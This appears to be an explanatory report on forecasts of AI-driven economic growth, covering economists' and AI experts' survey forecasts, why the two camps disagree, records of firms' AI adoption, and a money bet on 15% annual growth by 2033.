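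**For AI to raise growth, someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it.** In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. If machines replace the workers, the workers lose their wages, and the owners can't eat enough to make up for the lost demand. Some growth models leave this problem out. In one by Korinek and Suh, growth reaches 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%, and the economy still sells everything it makes. The owners could keep demand up for some years by building more machines, and a government could tax them and give the money to everyone else. A collapse in demand is therefore avoidable, but only if governments act about as quickly as machines replace workers.

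Rapid AI-driven growth depends on AI-driven cyberattacks not destroying much economic value. Lost output alone probably wouldn't prevent such growth. To bring growth down from 15% to below 10%, attacks would have to wipe out more than 4% of a year's output, equivalent to stopping the whole economy for over two weeks. They could do more harm by making firms afraid to connect AI to important systems, which would slow automation.

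**For explosive economic growth, AI has to automate research and make technology advance explosively.** Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites evidence that the US must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Optimists can reasonably reply that this means increasing research effort by about 5.5% a year, and that a company can add AI researchers much faster than a country can train human ones. But in late 2026 the research feedback loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, and drug trials and factory tests take time however many AI researchers there are.

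If each assumption had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be only 33%. That figure is too low, because the assumptions tend to hold or fail together. If robots can do almost any job, for instance, machines can make almost everything people want to buy. It is also doubtful that all five are necessary. In the A × K model, sufficiently productive machines give 20% growth with no acceleration in research, although building them would take a big technical advance.

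Still, Moll and Imas have the stronger case for the next 10 to 15 years, mainly because so much physical and organisational change would have to happen in that time. Even among Anthropic's economic scenarios, which have growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, only the most extreme reaches double digits, and it also has 12% unemployment.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

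The median respondent in every group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The median forecast among people who work on AI was therefore far below the 10 to 30% that the best-known insiders talk about.

The respondents also gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, outperforms every freelance software engineer and customer-service agent, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and gave 47% to a moderate one in which AI can do almost any five-day freelance software job.

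Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%, less than the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas offer as an argument against the optimists. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than under the baseline forecast. The economists were very unsure about this scenario, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. They mentioned the long delays with electricity and computers, shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population and trade wars.

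Karger and colleagues then found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of AI progress. They contrast this with Cunningham's view that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

A simplified forecast shows how this can happen. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance, with 3.5% growth in that case and 2.3% otherwise. The average is about 2.5%. If the economist becomes much more impressed by AI and raises that chance to 40%, the average rises only to 2.8%. If the chance stays at 14% but the economist comes to expect 15% growth in the rapid scenario, the average rises to 4.1%.

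The survey closed in February 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. Many of the respondents would probably give the rapid scenario a better chance today. But that alone would barely change their growth forecasts, so those forecasts give little reason to treat a new model as evidence that a boom is near.

### Why the two camps don't converge

Cunningham divides the people who make public forecasts into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3% a year to growth, while the insiders expect much more.

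In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow the disagreement between forecasters and AI experts about future economic growth. It asked 89 highly accurate forecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median forecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The participants then read each other's arguments, and could win prizes for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the AI experts' median was still 25%, while the forecasters' had dropped to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the opposing case well enough to satisfy its supporters, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

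The Asterisk essay concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to move far from their starting beliefs. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model gives either business as usual or an explosion, depending on assumptions nobody can yet check. Suppose one person starts with a 50% chance of explosive growth and another with 2%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming. The first moves to 67% and the second to 4%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 48 to 63 percentage points.

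The starting beliefs have little to do with AI. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the sceptic accepts that growth has occasionally reached double digits, but argues that a sudden supply of intelligence didn't cause those cases and that several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution haven't caused an explosion. A new benchmark result means very little to someone who gives that history a lot of weight. Someone who thinks no earlier technology could replace human thought will see it as mostly irrelevant. Research evidence from inside AI companies doesn't settle the disagreement either, because both sides can accept that AI is improving quickly.

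### How past forecasts have done

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, so researchers can compare those expectations with what the firms later did.

| When firms were asked | What they expected within six months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Share using AI up by more than a quarter | Up by 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% using AI | In line with plans by the end of June |
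| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Just over 20% | Just over 21% |

TechInformed reports the Bureau of Economic Analysis study's results for 2023 and late 2025, and Allen gives those for early 2025. A fair test of firms' plans is whether they predicted AI use better than assuming no change. In 2023 they hardly did, because firms expected about twice the increase that followed. In late 2025, when about 18% of firms used AI, the plans were off by one percentage point, while assuming no change would have been off by about three. More recently, firms have slightly underestimated their future AI use. The Census Bureau reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and Kent Applied's table puts actual use at 24.6% by early October.

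Firms' plans can also give early warning of a change in trend. EIG, an American research group, found that the share of firms planning to use AI began to rise in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use picked up. Plans are useful only for forecasting totals, though, because many individual answers turn out to be wrong. In Britain, most of the firms that took up AI in the following year had not planned to. TechInformed adds that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

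Long-range forecasts of adoption are harder to check because few have come due. Adoption has already reached the level that one forecast assumed, at least if any use at work counts. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model assumed that 40 to 50% of workers would be using AI by the end of its first decade. Two months later, the Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. If the decade began with the launch of ChatGPT, adoption reached that range seven years early. But Allen shows that only 12% used it every day, and the productivity gain that Penn Wharton expected to peak in 2032 hasn't come early, so a forecast that is much too slow on adoption can still be roughly right on growth.

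The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the opposite mistake at the turn of the century, when he argued that accelerating technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* compares this forecast with the record from 2002 to 2024, which didn't support it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that no ten-year period since 1992–2001 has had growth above 3.5%. One failed forecast is weak evidence about today's technologists, who have often been right about AI itself, but it is a good example of assuming too readily that fast technological progress will bring fast economic growth.

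### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has also bet money on his view, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and four others agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 in total and Moll's side $240,000.

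At odds of four to one, those betting on such growth risk $1 to win $4, so they break even if its chance is 20%. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and the others think it is higher. Twenty per cent by 2033 is high compared with the 25% that AI experts in 2022 gave to a similar event at any time this century. But it comes from five people who chose to bet, so it isn't a market estimate. The optimists might also value money less in an economy growing that fast, which gives them a reason to ask for better odds than their beliefs alone require.

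The terms prevent most accidental wins. Growth counts only relative to the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't qualify, and only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. But the threshold is very high. Moll would still win if income per person grew by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, which would nearly double it and be the largest boom in modern American history.
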